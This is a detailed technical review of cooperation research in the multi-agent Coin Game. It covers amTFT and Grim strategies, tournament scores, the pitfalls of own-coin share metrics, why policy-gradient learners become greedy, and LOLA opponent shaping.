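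The designer has to choose the threshold and the severity of the punishment. A higher threshold makes the agent less likely to retaliate because of an error in its estimates, but it also lets the partner steal more without being punished. A more severe punishment deters stealing more strongly, but it also makes false alarms reduce both agents' rewards more.

Running simulations at every step takes a lot of computation, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried training a network to estimate the debit directly. Selective agents never take each other's coins, so their games contained no examples of the moves for which the estimate mattered most. The researchers had to add a second round of training in which one agent mixed selective, greedy and random play. The resulting network was good enough to maintain cooperation, though the simulations still did better.

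### When the threat is large enough

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that amTFT can make cooperation the partner's best choice. Let *d*ₘₐₓ be the most that Blue could ever gain from a single deviation while both agents otherwise play selectively. Let V(*s*, selective) be Blue's expected discounted return from position *s* if both agents are selective from then on, and V(*s*, greedy) its return if both are greedy. Let δ be the discount per step. The condition is that, for every position *s*,

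V(*s*, selective) − V(*s*, greedy) > *d*ₘₐₓ/δ.

The condition is that Blue loses more from the end of mutual restraint than it could gain from its most profitable deviation. The gain is divided by δ because the punishment starts one step later. If the condition holds, a fully informed Blue earns the most by being selective when Red is selective and greedy when Red is punishing it. If the two agents start in the selective phase, they then cooperate forever.

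The proof uses a standard result that a policy is optimal if no single deviation from it increases the total discounted reward. Blue's state is the board position and the number of punishment steps left. The proof assumes that while Red is punishing, Blue can do no better than to be greedy too. While Red is selective, Blue gains at most *d*ₘₐₓ by deviating. Blue would lose more than this under permanent punishment and, because later rewards are discounted, also under a long enough temporary punishment.

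The theorem assumes exact values and no noise. Its condition is also stricter than necessary, because it must hold in every position. When a red coin is right beside Blue, greed gives Blue a point immediately, and by a rough estimate with the 2017 settings, mutual restraint is worth only about 0.6 points more to Blue than mutual greed. This is less than the one point Blue gains by taking the coin, so the condition probably fails there. But Red's punishment begins only after Blue has taken the coin, when the board is usually empty. From an empty board, mutual restraint is worth about 1.7 points more to Blue than mutual greed, which is enough to deter Blue from taking the coin.

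### The 2017 tournament

The tournament that supplied the scores for selective and greedy agents also included amTFT and a version of Grim. Lerer and Peysakhovich played 1,000 games for each pairing. The table shows the average score of the agent named at the left. (The paper seems to have swapped the captions of its two tournament tables. These figures come from the one with "Coins" in its heading.)

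| | against selective | against greedy | against amTFT | against Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **selective** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| **greedy** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| **Grim** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

Two selective agents collected 136 coins between them. At ten or more steps per coin, their tournament games must have lasted over 1,300 steps, much longer than the 500-step average in training.

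Lerer and Peysakhovich summarised the results with three measures. *SelfMatch* is a strategy's score against itself. *Safety* is its score against a greedy agent minus what a greedy agent would have scored in its place. *IncentC* is how much a partner facing the strategy gains by being selective instead of greedy.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| selective | 68 | −58 | −41 |
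| greedy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT has a positive IncentC. A partner facing it scores 65 by being selective and 32 by being greedy. Against each of the other strategies, a partner does better by being greedy.

The protection is incomplete, because amTFT returns to the selective policy after every punishment and a greedy partner can then steal again. The scores suggest that amTFT was selective for about 28% of the game. Against the greedy agent, it would have scored −56 if it had been selective throughout and 2 if it had been greedy throughout, and it actually scored −14. The greedy agent would have scored 109 and 2 in those two cases, and its actual score of 32 gives the same figure.

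A similar calculation gives the rate of false alarms. Against a selective partner, which never steals on purpose, amTFT scored 69 and its partner 65, instead of 68 each. Both scores are consistent with amTFT being greedy for about 2.4% of the game. Two amTFT agents that made mistakes independently at this rate should score about 66 each. They scored 63, possibly because when Red wrongly punishes Blue, Blue sees Red stealing its coins and punishes Red in turn.

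### Why Grim fails against itself

In theory, Grim has the strongest deterrent of any strategy. But in the tournament, two Grim agents scored only 2 points each, the same as two greedy agents. Even against a selective partner, Grim scored 109, the same as a greedy agent, so it must have turned greedy almost immediately, although its partner had done nothing wrong.

The reason is that this version of Grim, which Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted from an earlier algorithm for repeated games, treats any unexpected move as defection. It compares each of its partner's moves with the move its own copy of the selective policy would have made, and becomes greedy for the rest of the game at the first difference. But a selective player often has several moves to choose from. If Blue's coin is one square up and one square to the right, Blue can go up first or right first. While the board is empty, it can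 wander anywhere. Two networks trained separately will make different choices in such cases. Even if they agreed on 95% of their moves, they would have about an 8% chance of agreeing on 50 in a row.

An amTFT agent avoids this by estimating the value of a move. Going up first or right first leads to the same coin at the same time, so the estimated debit is zero on average and the agent stays selective. In the modified Pong game, Grim did as badly as greedy agents, scoring −7 against itself, compared with −2 for amTFT.

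### Partners that look for ways to cheat

The tournament tested amTFT against only a few fixed strategies, and a cleverer partner might exploit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent against a fixed amTFT agent, and the selfish agent learned to cooperate.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) tests other trained agents more directly, using tree search to approximate the most profitable way to play against a given agent. Tree search simulates many possible continuations before each move. The best response to agents trained with the paper's own method was always to cooperate, and these agents also cooperated fully with copies of themselves, so a pair of them is close to a cooperative equilibrium in the Coin Game itself, not only in a simplified model. Full cooperation was not the best response to agents trained with an older method, POLA.

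### What amTFT needs to know

Foerster and colleagues object that the reciprocity in amTFT is built in. The agent learns how to be selective and how to be greedy, but its designers wrote the rule for switching between the two. amTFT is still evidence that restraint can be stable, but it cannot show how selfish agents might come to reciprocate by themselves.

The method also requires knowing the partner's rewards, to estimate what the partner gained. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, removes this requirement. Its agent uses only its own average reward so far. It is selective while the average is above a threshold and greedy while it is below. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both players cooperated and what it would earn if it cooperated with a greedy partner. In the per-coin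 model, these averages are 0.5 and −0.25. A threshold of 0.35, one fifth of the way from the first to the second, would let Blue go for one red coin in five before Red responded.

This approach needs far less computation, but it reacts slowly when harm is rare and large. Tests used a version of Pong where a player who concedes a goal usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot. In short games, greedy opponents could exploit the new agent before its average reflected the damage, but they could not exploit amTFT, which responds to the expected effect of a move.

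Both methods assume that the agents agree on what cooperation is. In the Coin Game this is easy, because each agent has its own colour. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found that separately trained agents typically cooperated in the ordinary Coin Game. They also built a version in which the highest joint score favours one of the players. Some amTFT agents aimed for the highest total, while others also gave weight to equality. Agents with different aims did much worse when they played each other. An agent sometimes classified its partner's attempt at a fairer split as defection and punished it.

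## Measuring cooperation by the share of own-coloured coins

Researchers often report the *own-coin share* to show whether agents have learned to leave each other's coins alone. It is the number of own coins an agent collects divided by all the coins it collects. If Red picks up 30 red coins and 10 blue ones, its share is 75%. The *pooled* share counts both agents' coins together. If Blue picks up 9 blue coins and 1 red one, Blue's share is 90% and the pooled share is 39 out of 50, or 78%. The pooled share is lower than the 82.5% average of the two agents' shares because Red collected four times as many coins as Blue.

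### From the share to the score

An own coin adds one point to the joint score and a mismatched coin removes one. If *q* is the pooled share, the average joint reward per collected coin is therefore

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

| Pooled share *q* | Own coins in every ten | Mismatched coins in every ten | Joint reward per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 0.6 |
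| 100% | 10 | 0 | 1 |

At a share of 60%, the pair earns only a fifth as much per coin as it would with full restraint. In the per-coin model, when both agents behave alike, 2*q* − 1 is also the proportion of mismatched coins that each agent leaves alone, so at 60% each agent still goes for four out of five mismatched coins.

The formula gives points per coin, so a pair with a lower share can still score higher by collecting more coins. Thirty coins at 80% are worth 18 points, while twenty coins at 90% are worth 16.

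The formula also assumes the usual penalty. If the owner loses *p* points, the joint reward per coin is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), and the pair breaks even at a share of 1 − 1/*p*. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give the penalty as 1 point in their text and as 2 in the figure that explains the rules. They also write that agents that ignore colour earn nothing on average, which is true only if the penalty is 2. With a penalty of 1, such a pair would gain half a point per coin.

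### The baseline for agents that ignore colour

If red and blue coins are equally common and two similar agents take whatever they can reach, about half of the coins they take will be their own colour. The greedy pairs in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament took an estimated 70 own-coloured coins and 66 mismatched ones, a pooled share of about 51.5%.

With *N* agents and *N* equally common colours, the baseline share for agents that ignore colour is 1/*N*. The break-even share stays at 50%, because an own-coloured coin is still worth +1 to the group and a mismatched coin −1. Four agents that ignore colour would have a share of 25% and lose an average of half a point per coin as a group. With a share of 40%, they would be well above the baseline but still losing points.

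A single agent's baseline also depends on its partner. In the per-coin model, a greedy agent has a share of 50% against another greedy agent. Against a selective agent, the same policy gives it a share of two thirds, because it collects all of its own coins and half of its partner's. A rise in one agent's share may therefore reflect its partner's restraint rather than its own.

### High shares without cooperation

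The pooled share determines the joint reward per coin but not how the agents divide it. The table gives average payoffs per coin for four cases. The first three follow the per-coin model, and in the last, Red wins every race.

| Behaviour | Red's share | Blue's share | Pooled share | Red's payoff | Blue's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red greedy, Blue selective | 67% | 100% | 75% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
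| Both go for half of the mismatched coins | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both greedy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Red collects every coin | 50% | none | 50% | 1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, the pooled share is 75% both when one agent exploits the other and when the two share the gains equally. Reporting each agent's share separately would reveal the difference, but the exploited agent would have the perfect score, because the share measures how an agent treats its partner rather than how well the agent itself does.

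The last two rows also have the same pooled share, and a result close to the last row has occurred in practice. Lee and colleagues ran the published code for M-FOS, a method for steering how another agent learns. Over 240 steps, M-FOS scored about 71 points and its naive partner about −75. Their joint score was only slightly negative, so the pooled share must have been just under 50%, about the same as for two greedy agents.

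*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced M-FOS, reports that the naive learner picked up more of its own coins when it played against M-FOS. M-FOS scored 44.26 against the naive learner and 20.56 against another M-FOS agent. The naive learner's rising share of own-coloured coins therefore mainly benefited M-FOS, which could keep taking the learner's coins while the learner took fewer of its coins.

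An agent can also have a high share because it does very little. If Blue collects one blue coin and no others, its share is 100%. If it collects no coins, its share is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. The share is also unreliable when an agent collects few coins. An agent that collects four coins without regard to colour has a 31% chance of a share of at least 75%.

An agent may collect few coins because of how its partner plays. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* found that an experienced agent could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, which kept the beginner from learning. The paper recommends checking that a new naive learner can still learn against a fully trained naive learner. In the Coin Game, showing each agent the board from its own position instead of from a fixed viewpoint helped.

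Even if two agents collect many coins and have a share of 100%, they may be unconditional cooperators, which are easy to exploit, or they may be agents that would retaliate if their partner took a coin of their colour. The share can't distinguish the two types until a partner takes such a coin.

Finally, greedy agents can raise their share by taking their own coins first so that the other agent can't. Suppose that on a fifth of its pickups, Red can choose between a red and a blue coin and always takes the red one first, while the rest of its pickups are half red and half blue. Its share is then 60%. If Blue does the same, the pair earns 0.2 points per coin, but neither agent has given up anything for the other.

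### Adding coin counts and separate returns

Most of these ambiguities disappear if a study reports two numbers for each agent: how many coins it collected and what share of them were its own. If Red collected *n*₁ coins and Blue collected *n*₂ coins with a share of *q*₂, then

Red's return = *n*₁ − 2(1 − *q*₂)*n*₂,

and Blue's return follows in the same way. Red's own share does not appear in Red's return. In the exploitation example, Red collects 0.75 coins per round with a share of two thirds, and Blue collects 0.25 with a share of 100%. The formula gives Red 0.75 points and Blue 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

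Each agent's returns are enough to show exploitation. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* reports that its own method, SHAPER, averaged 4.63 points per game while its naive partner averaged −3.35. A version of M-FOS averaged 3.13 and its partner 2.27. Both joint scores are positive, so both pooled shares were above one half, but of the two partners, only M-FOS's had a positive score.

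DeRieux and Saad (2024) use three measures in *EQMARL*. Their method trains agents using entangled quantum circuits, which they simulate on ordinary computers.

- The *score* is the sum of both agents' rewards over a game, without discounting.
- *Total coins collected* measures how active the agents were.
- The *own coin rate* is the own-coin share. (The printed formula adds up a separate ratio for every agent and step, which could exceed 1, but none of the reported rates do.)

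Their results show why the share is not enough on its own. Two of the systems they compared, one with a classical network and one with a small quantum network, had almost the same average own coin rate during training, 85.0% and 84.8%, but their average scores were 14.2 and 6.6. Because the shares were nearly equal, most of the gap in scores must come from the number of coins collected, so the classical system probably collected about twice as many.

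These measures describe the pair as a whole, so they can't show whether one agent gained at the other's expense. That matters less in this experiment because DeRieux and Saad trained the agents on the sum of their rewards. Their best system's average rate of 96% shows that the agents learned to tell the colours apart and act on the difference, but it is no evidence that selfish agents would cooperate. In the paper's reward table, the agent that picks up a mismatched coin also loses the 2 points, not the coin's owner. Under that rule, even a selfish agent would want to avoid mismatched coins, and the pair would break even when two thirds of the coins they collected were their own colour, instead of half.

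Zhou and colleagues report the number of coins of each colour as well as the share. They tested a *Reciprocator*, an agent with an extra reward for returning the help or harm it receives, against a naive learner. As the naive learner's share rose, both agents kept collecting coins at close to the fastest possible pace, so the change came from which coins they took, not how many. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with M-FOS, which in their experiments got to the coins first and so kept the naive learner from learning.

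The share is more informative when researchers split it by what happened before, because an overall average can hide how an agent responds to earlier moves. The SHAPER study groups moments in the game by whether each agent last took a coin of its own colour, last took a mismatched one, or has not yet taken any. An unconditional cooperator would be likely to take its own colour next in every situation. SHAPER's probability of doing so was only about 25% when it had last taken a mismatched coin and its partner had last taken an own coin. The paper interprets this as an occasional reward that keeps the partner from giving up on restraint altogether.

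### Testing agents against scripted partners

Researchers can also replace the partner with one whose behaviour they control. The per-coin model predicts the following shares and payoffs per round for the tested agent:

| Tested agent | Against a selective partner | Against a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67%, 0.75 points | 50%, 0 points |
| Always selective | 100%, 0.5 points | 100%, −0.25 points |
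| Reciprocating | 100%, 0.5 points | towards 50%, towards 0 points |

Against a greedy partner, a falling share is a good sign because it means the agent has stopped letting its partner exploit it. This test separates reciprocators from unconditional cooperators, but a greedy agent also passes it, so researchers need to test with the selective partner too. Doing so also helps identify agents that were only guarding their coins. When nobody threatens its coins, a selfish agent has no reason to collect them first, whereas a restrained agent still leaves mismatched coins alone.

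*Melting Pot 2.0* has seven such scenarios for the game, which it calls Coins. The tested agents have never played with the scripted partner before and do not train further during the test.

| Scenario | Scripted partner | Best policy according to *Melting Pot 2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always selective or always greedy | Greedy |
| 1 | Turns greedy for 150 steps after three mismatched pickups within 150 steps | Selective |
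| 2 | Turns greedy for 100 steps after one mismatched pickup | Selective |
| 3 | After three mismatched pickups within 150 steps, spends 75 steps being spiteful and 75 being greedy | Selective |
| 4 | After one mismatched pickup, spends 50 steps being spiteful, then 50 being greedy if the thefts have stopped | Selective |
| 5 | Always selective | Greedy |
| 6 | Always greedy | Greedy |

A spiteful partner goes for the tested agent's coins first, even when this lowers its own reward, so its own-coin share can drop well below one half. Pure restraint is not quite the best policy in scenarios 1 and 3, because an agent could take two mismatched coins in every 150 steps without triggering punishment.

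No fixed policy does well in all seven scenarios. An agent that takes every coin is punished in scenarios 1 to 4, and one that never takes a mismatched coin misses points in the other three. The best own-coin share therefore depends on the partner, and a high average across the scenarios is not necessarily a good result.

*Melting Pot 2.0* scores the tested agents by their own average return. It suggests the partners' return as a secondary measure, which would show whether the tested agents did well by harming others. In scenario 5, for example, an agent scores best by exploiting a cooperative partner.

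The published scores for Coins are also misleading because of how the benchmark rescales them. A score of 0 usually corresponds to an agent that moves at random, and 1 to an agent trained specifically for that scenario. In Coins, the random agent had a large negative return, which inflated the other agents' normalised scores. As a hypothetical example, if the random agent scored −100 and the specialist 50, an agent with a return of zero would get a normalised score of 0.67. The researchers looked at how the trained agents played and found that none had learned to cooperate.

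### A control run that passed the test

Small differences in the share are hard to interpret without control runs. Lee and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce the Reciprocator's effect on a naive learner before using the method in their own tournament. They wrote down the conditions for success in advance:

- The naive partner's own-coin share had to reach at least 0.52 in three out of four training runs.
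- The average over the four runs had to be at least 0.56.
- In control runs, where two naive learners trained together without a Reciprocator, the share could not exceed 0.52.

The partner's share of own-coloured coins averaged 0.617, and all four runs passed the 0.52 threshold. But one of the two control runs also passed, at 0.531, while the other reached 0.473. Lee and colleagues called the check "uninformative". They kept the Reciprocator in their Coin Game tournament but flagged its result, both for this reason and because the original effect took about 25 games to appear and their matches lasted only 16.

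The Reciprocator may well have worked, since the average of 0.617 is 9 percentage points above the higher control and 14 above the lower one. But the threshold of 0.52 is too low, because a pair of ordinary naive learners can pass it by themselves. A study that reported only a rise in its partner's share from 50% to 53% would have found no more than the controls also produce.

More coins per run would not have solved this. Lee and colleagues' settings for the Reciprocator run 512 games in parallel. If the naive learner collected four coins in each, its share would be based on about 2,000 coins, and luck with the colours would typically shift it by only about one percentage point. The two controls were almost six points apart. Most of that gap probably comes from training, since agents that start from different random *seeds* can learn different behaviour. Measuring how large those differences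 usually are would take more runs.

Four runs and two controls are too few for that. Even if all four Reciprocator runs had beaten both controls, that ordering would occur one time in 15 if the method had no effect. The chance would fall to one in 70 with four controls, and to one in 12,870 with eight runs on each side, the number Zhou and colleagues used for their Reciprocator results.

More seeds would show whether the naive learner's share rises, but not why. In the per-coin model, a completely greedy agent has a share of 67% against a selective partner, which is more than the 61.7% in the reproduction. If the Reciprocator had become more selective, the naive learner's share could therefore have risen even if its own policy stayed the same. The controls cannot rule this out, because neither agent in them was a Reciprocator. A more direct test would be to save copies of the naive learner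 at several points in training and have each one play against the same scripted partner. Any lasting rise in share would then have to come from a change in the naive learner's policy.

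## Why independent learners end up taking every coin

Restraint can be an equilibrium of the Coin Game, but two agents still have to learn it. Most independent learners use a *policy gradient* method, which changes the policy in small steps in whichever direction seems to raise the agent's own return. From most starting points, these steps lead the agents to take every coin.

### How a policy gradient works

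A policy network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the agent's return would change if that parameter rose slightly and everything else stayed the same, including the other agent. Foerster and colleagues write the naive learner's update as

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of its own return.

On the real board, an agent can't calculate this gradient exactly, so it estimates the gradient from play. Suppose a blue coin appears next to Red in many games. Red picks its moves at random according to its policy, so it steps onto the coin in some games and walks past in others. After a batch of games, the method compares the reward that followed each move with a baseline, roughly the reward Red normally gets from that position. Moves followed by more reward than the baseline become more likely, and the others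 become less likely. Stepping onto the coin immediately gives Red a point, so Red learns to do it more often.

In the per-coin model, the gradient is a single number. Red's average per round is 0.5 + 0.25*x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the probabilities that Red and Blue go for each other's coins. Red's gradient in *x*₁ is +0.25 whatever Blue does, and Blue's gradient in *x*₂ is also +0.25. With a step size of 0.8, each update raises both probabilities by 0.2:

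| Updates so far | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Each agent's return per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

At each update, Red's own change adds 0.05 to its return, as its gradient predicted, but Blue's change subtracts 0.15, so Red's return falls by 0.10. After five updates, Red's return has fallen to zero.

Unequal starting points lead to the same outcome. If Red starts at 0.6 and Blue at 0.1, Red's return falls from 0.575 to zero. Blue's return starts at 0.075, drops to −0.125 while Red is still taking more of Blue's coins, and then climbs back to zero as Blue catches up. During that climb, taking more of Red's coins does make Blue better off.

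A neural network's behaviour changes more slowly when its action probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the network produces *x* through a sigmoid function, the gradient shrinks in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), so an agent that takes 1% of mismatched coins changes about 25 times more slowly than one that takes half of them. Two agents that rarely take mismatched coins could therefore stay that way for a while, but nothing in the model would make them take fewer.

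### What the lost points teach

When Blue takes a red coin, Red receives −2, and Red's learning method must estimate how Red's own moves affected that loss. In the per-coin model they had no effect, because Blue's decision doesn't depend on whether Red went for a blue coin earlier. The losses are about equally common after Red goes for a blue coin and after it leaves one alone, so they cancel out when the two choices are compared over many games.

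On the real board, Red can prevent some losses by reaching red coins first, so the penalty trains Red to guard its own coins but gives Blue no incentive to leave them alone.

The losses also make Red's rewards noisier, but noise is a poor explanation for greed. Against a greedy Blue, greed's 0.25 advantage would reach twice its standard error in fewer than 200 rounds of each behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich updated their agents after batches of 32 games, which each contained around 1,200 coins at about 13 steps per coin.

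Red's update ignores Red's influence on what Blue will learn next. The update would be the same even if Red knew Blue's current policy perfectly, because Red's gradient in the per-coin model is +0.25 for every value of *x*₂. Out-of-date information about a changing agent, another common explanation for why agents take every coin, therefore does no harm in this model, though it can make learning unstable in many games.

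### The training runs

The main experimental evidence comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's 100 self-play runs of 40,000 games. Pairs of agents became greedy when each was rewarded for its own score, and selective when both were rewarded for the summed score. The 18 runs of the modified Pong game split the same way.

The per-coin model predicts this reversal. With summed rewards, raising *x*₁ still gains Red 0.25, but Blue's loss of 0.75 now counts too, so Red's gradient is −0.5, twice the size of the selfish gradient and opposite in sign. With the same step size, two fully greedy agents would become fully selective in three updates.

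Foerster and colleagues repeated the selfish half of the experiment with different agents. Their naive learners, which had recurrent networks and trained on batches of 4,000 games, collected coins indiscriminately over 10 runs.

Recent experiments give similar results, although few papers report figures for two ordinary learners playing each other. The most useful figures come from Lee and colleagues, whose two control runs had own-coin shares of 47.3% and 53.1%.

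Their tournament adds results for two kinds of independent learner. One used PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The other used a learning rule that Lee and colleagues had trained a network to discover. In the Coin Game, this rule could only rescale the steps of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. It left them almost unchanged, so in practice the agent using it was also an independent learner.

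| Pair | First agent's points per step | Second agent's points per step |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE-like and REINFORCE-like | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| PPO and PPO | about −0.01 | about −0.01 |
| REINFORCE-like and PPO | 0.230 | −0.216 |

The figure for the PPO pair is an estimate from the paper's normalised scores. This three-by-three board always holds one coin of each colour, so two agents that took only coins of their own colour could each score about 0.7 points per step, far more than the agents in any of the three pairs did.

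The first two rows are weak evidence of learned greed. The agents started from scratch and played only 16 short episodes, and two agents that had learned nothing would also score about zero. The third row is stronger evidence because, although the two agents' scores almost cancel out, one was clearly collecting the other's coins. The faster learner gained while the slower one lost.

The same PPO learner averaged −0.289 points per step against the four other methods in the tournament. This score measures how easily other agents can exploit it, not how two such learners behave together.

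Altmann and colleagues ran much longer tests, with 20 runs of 40,000 episodes in both a two-agent and a four-agent version. Their independent learners remained less cooperative than agents using the paper's incentive scheme, though the paper plots the own-coin shares without giving the figures. Altmann and colleagues also prove that the scale of the rewards doesn't affect these learners, which rescale their returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before each update. The learners would therefore learn the same thing from rewards of +10 and −20 as from +1 and −2.

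### Why memory alone does not help

An agent needs memory to reciprocate, but memory alone isn't enough. The recurrent networks of Foerster and colleagues had memory and still learned to take every coin, as did the selfish agents of McKee and colleagues. For an agent to learn reciprocity, the gradient must also move its policy in that direction.

A small extension of the per-coin model gives the condition. Suppose Blue remembers whether Red was willing to steal in the previous round. Let *g* be the increase in Blue's probability of stealing after Red was willing to steal, compared with after Red held back. Tit-for-tat has a *g* of 1, and an agent that ignores the past has a *g* of 0. Stealing still earns Red 0.25, but it now also costs Red 0.75*g* in the next round, because Blue is more likely to steal back. Ignoring discounting, Red's gradient becomes

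0.25 − 0.75*g*,

so Red learns restraint only if *g* is greater than 1/3. With the discount of 0.77 per coin estimated for the 2017 rules, *g* would have to be above 0.43.

Blue's untrained network generally doesn't treat Red differently after a theft, so *g* starts close to zero and Red first learns to steal. Blue likewise gains from rewarding Red's restraint only if Red responds strongly enough to Blue's behaviour, so neither agent benefits from becoming a reciprocator unless the other already is one. Until then, Blue's probability of stealing rises both after a theft and after restraint. Once both agents steal in every round, neither encounters any restraint to reward.

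*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) studies a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can predict how its opponent will act against it and choose its own action accordingly. This ability is more powerful than memory, and two such players could cooperate even in a single round. Ordinary gradient learners still end up defecting, although better policies are available to them.

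### Why defection attracts more learners

The set of starting points from which learning leads to a particular outcome is called that outcome's *basin of attraction*. The condition on *g* gives a rough idea of how large these basins are. If Blue's two probabilities of stealing were random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between them would be greater than 1/3 in only two out of nine cases. The chance that both agents start with such a gap would be about 5%. Restraint therefore starts at a large disadvantage, although this estimate covers only the direction of the first learning step, and the agents could still change direction later.

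Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could remove almost every other difficulty. Each agent's policy was four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Policies of this form include tit-for-tat, Grim and win-stay-lose-shift. The agents played the first round as if both had just cooperated, the most favourable start possible. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average.

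Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point, and mutual defection gave 0. An agent that defected on a cooperator got *w*, and the cooperator lost 1.5*w*. If *w* is 2, for example, Grim can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least one half, and here it was 95%. Cooperation could therefore easily be an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people do learn to cooperate in experiments with similar payoffs, but their agents did so reliably only when cooperation was the dominant action, meaning the better choice whatever the other agent does.

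The paper is inconsistent about when cooperation becomes dominant. In the text, *w* has to be below 0, but a figure caption describes cooperation as dominant at 0.5. The printed payoffs support the text. At 0.5, cooperating is better against a cooperator (1 instead of 0.5), but defecting is still better against a defector (0 instead of −0.75). Under either reading, learners cooperated reliably only at values of *w* where the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

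Foerster and colleagues also removed sampling noise. Their naive learners had the same kind of memory but calculated their gradients exactly, from a formula, instead of estimating them from play. Each agent received −2 per round for mutual defection and −1 for mutual cooperation. Over 50 runs, the average reward was −1.98 per round with a standard deviation of 0.14, which matches 49 pairs defecting and one cooperating. Better gradient estimates would therefore not make independent learners cooperate.

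Mutual defection is also easier to maintain than mutual cooperation. If Blue always defects, small changes in its policy don't alter Red's best reply, so Red's gradient keeps pointing toward defection. Cooperation between reciprocators depends on each agent retaliating when the other defects. While both cooperate, they get almost no practice at retaliating, so the gradient does little to maintain that response. If it gradually weakens, defection becomes more rewarding than cooperation again.

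Cooperation can spread more easily in evolutionary models. A few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors lose one round to each defector but do very well when they meet each other. In a long game, the gain can easily outweigh the loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this argument doesn't apply to a pair of learners. Red has only one partner and changes its policy gradually, so it can't switch to tit-for-tat all at once and then look for another tit-for-tat player.

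Not every learner with memory ends up defecting, since the simulated agents of Geng and colleagues learned win-stay, lose-shift. The learning method and the amount of exploration affect the outcome, and the evidence for greed is strongest for the policy gradient methods that researchers normally use in the Coin Game.

### Is greed a failure of training?

Agents may finish a game with 2 points instead of a possible 68 because the network is too small, the training too short or the method too crude for them to learn to leave some coins alone. The summed-reward runs partly rule this out, because the same network easily learned to take coins selectively. But those agents had a different reward, so a stricter test would keep the selfish reward and let agents earn more points for themselves by leaving some coins alone.

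Lerer and Peysakhovich ran such a test. They fixed the policy of one agent, the *teacher*, and trained a new selfish agent, the *learner*, against it. The learner started from nothing and cared only about its own score. Only the teacher differed between the conditions:

- **Selective teacher.** The learner found out that the teacher never retaliates and took its coins.
- **Greedy teacher.** The learner became greedy too, but much more slowly. A fully trained greedy agent reaches coins so quickly that a beginner rarely gets one, and so has little reward to learn from.
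- **amTFT teacher.** Because this teacher punishes theft, the learner learned to leave its coins alone, and both agents scored more as a result.

Each time, the learner learned whichever policy, selective or greedy, had scored better against that teacher in the tournament. A selfish learner can therefore learn restraint in the Coin Game when restraint earns it more reward. This is good evidence that greed is a response to the partner rather than a result of the learner's incompetence.

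Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the test in the modified Pong game but couldn't, because the threat of punishment works there only if agents give a lot of weight to distant rewards, and the training method was unstable when they did. Although each learner in greedy self-play responds sensibly to its partner, the two together miss an outcome that both would prefer.

Unlike agents in self-play, the amTFT teacher also had the advantage of not learning. Its designers had fixed its rule for retaliating, so it kept punishing thefts for as long as the learner needed to learn that they led to punishment. If the teacher had been a naive learner too, training could have changed that rule. And if the other agent had learned to take only its own coins but not to retaliate, the teacher's gradient would have favored taking that agent's coins.

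## Learning rules that take the other agent's learning into account

The amTFT teacher taught a selfish learner restraint because Lerer and Peysakhovich had programmed it to punish theft. Other researchers have looked for learning rules that lead agents to this kind of behaviour by themselves. They start from what a naive learner ignores: its partner is learning too, and what the partner learns depends on how the first agent plays. *Opponent shaping* means learning in a way that takes account of this influence and uses it. (An "opponent" here is any other player, including one worth cooperating with.)

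### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA, after the title of their paper, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of Red's and Blue's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their returns. A naive Red tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent playing Red tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

which is Red's return after Blue has taken one more learning step, Δθ₂. Red assumes that Blue is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ is the gradient of Blue's own return multiplied by a step size η. If the step is small, Red's objective is approximately

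V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Blue's learning step depends on θ₁, because Red's behaviour affects which moves pay off for Blue. LOLA follows this dependence when it calculates Red's gradient. With δ as Red's own step size, the update is

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive learner's update. The extra term multiplies two quantities: how much Red's return would change if Blue's parameters changed, and how a change in Red's policy would alter the direction in which Blue learns. This product moves Red towards policies that lead Blue to learn behaviour that benefits Red.

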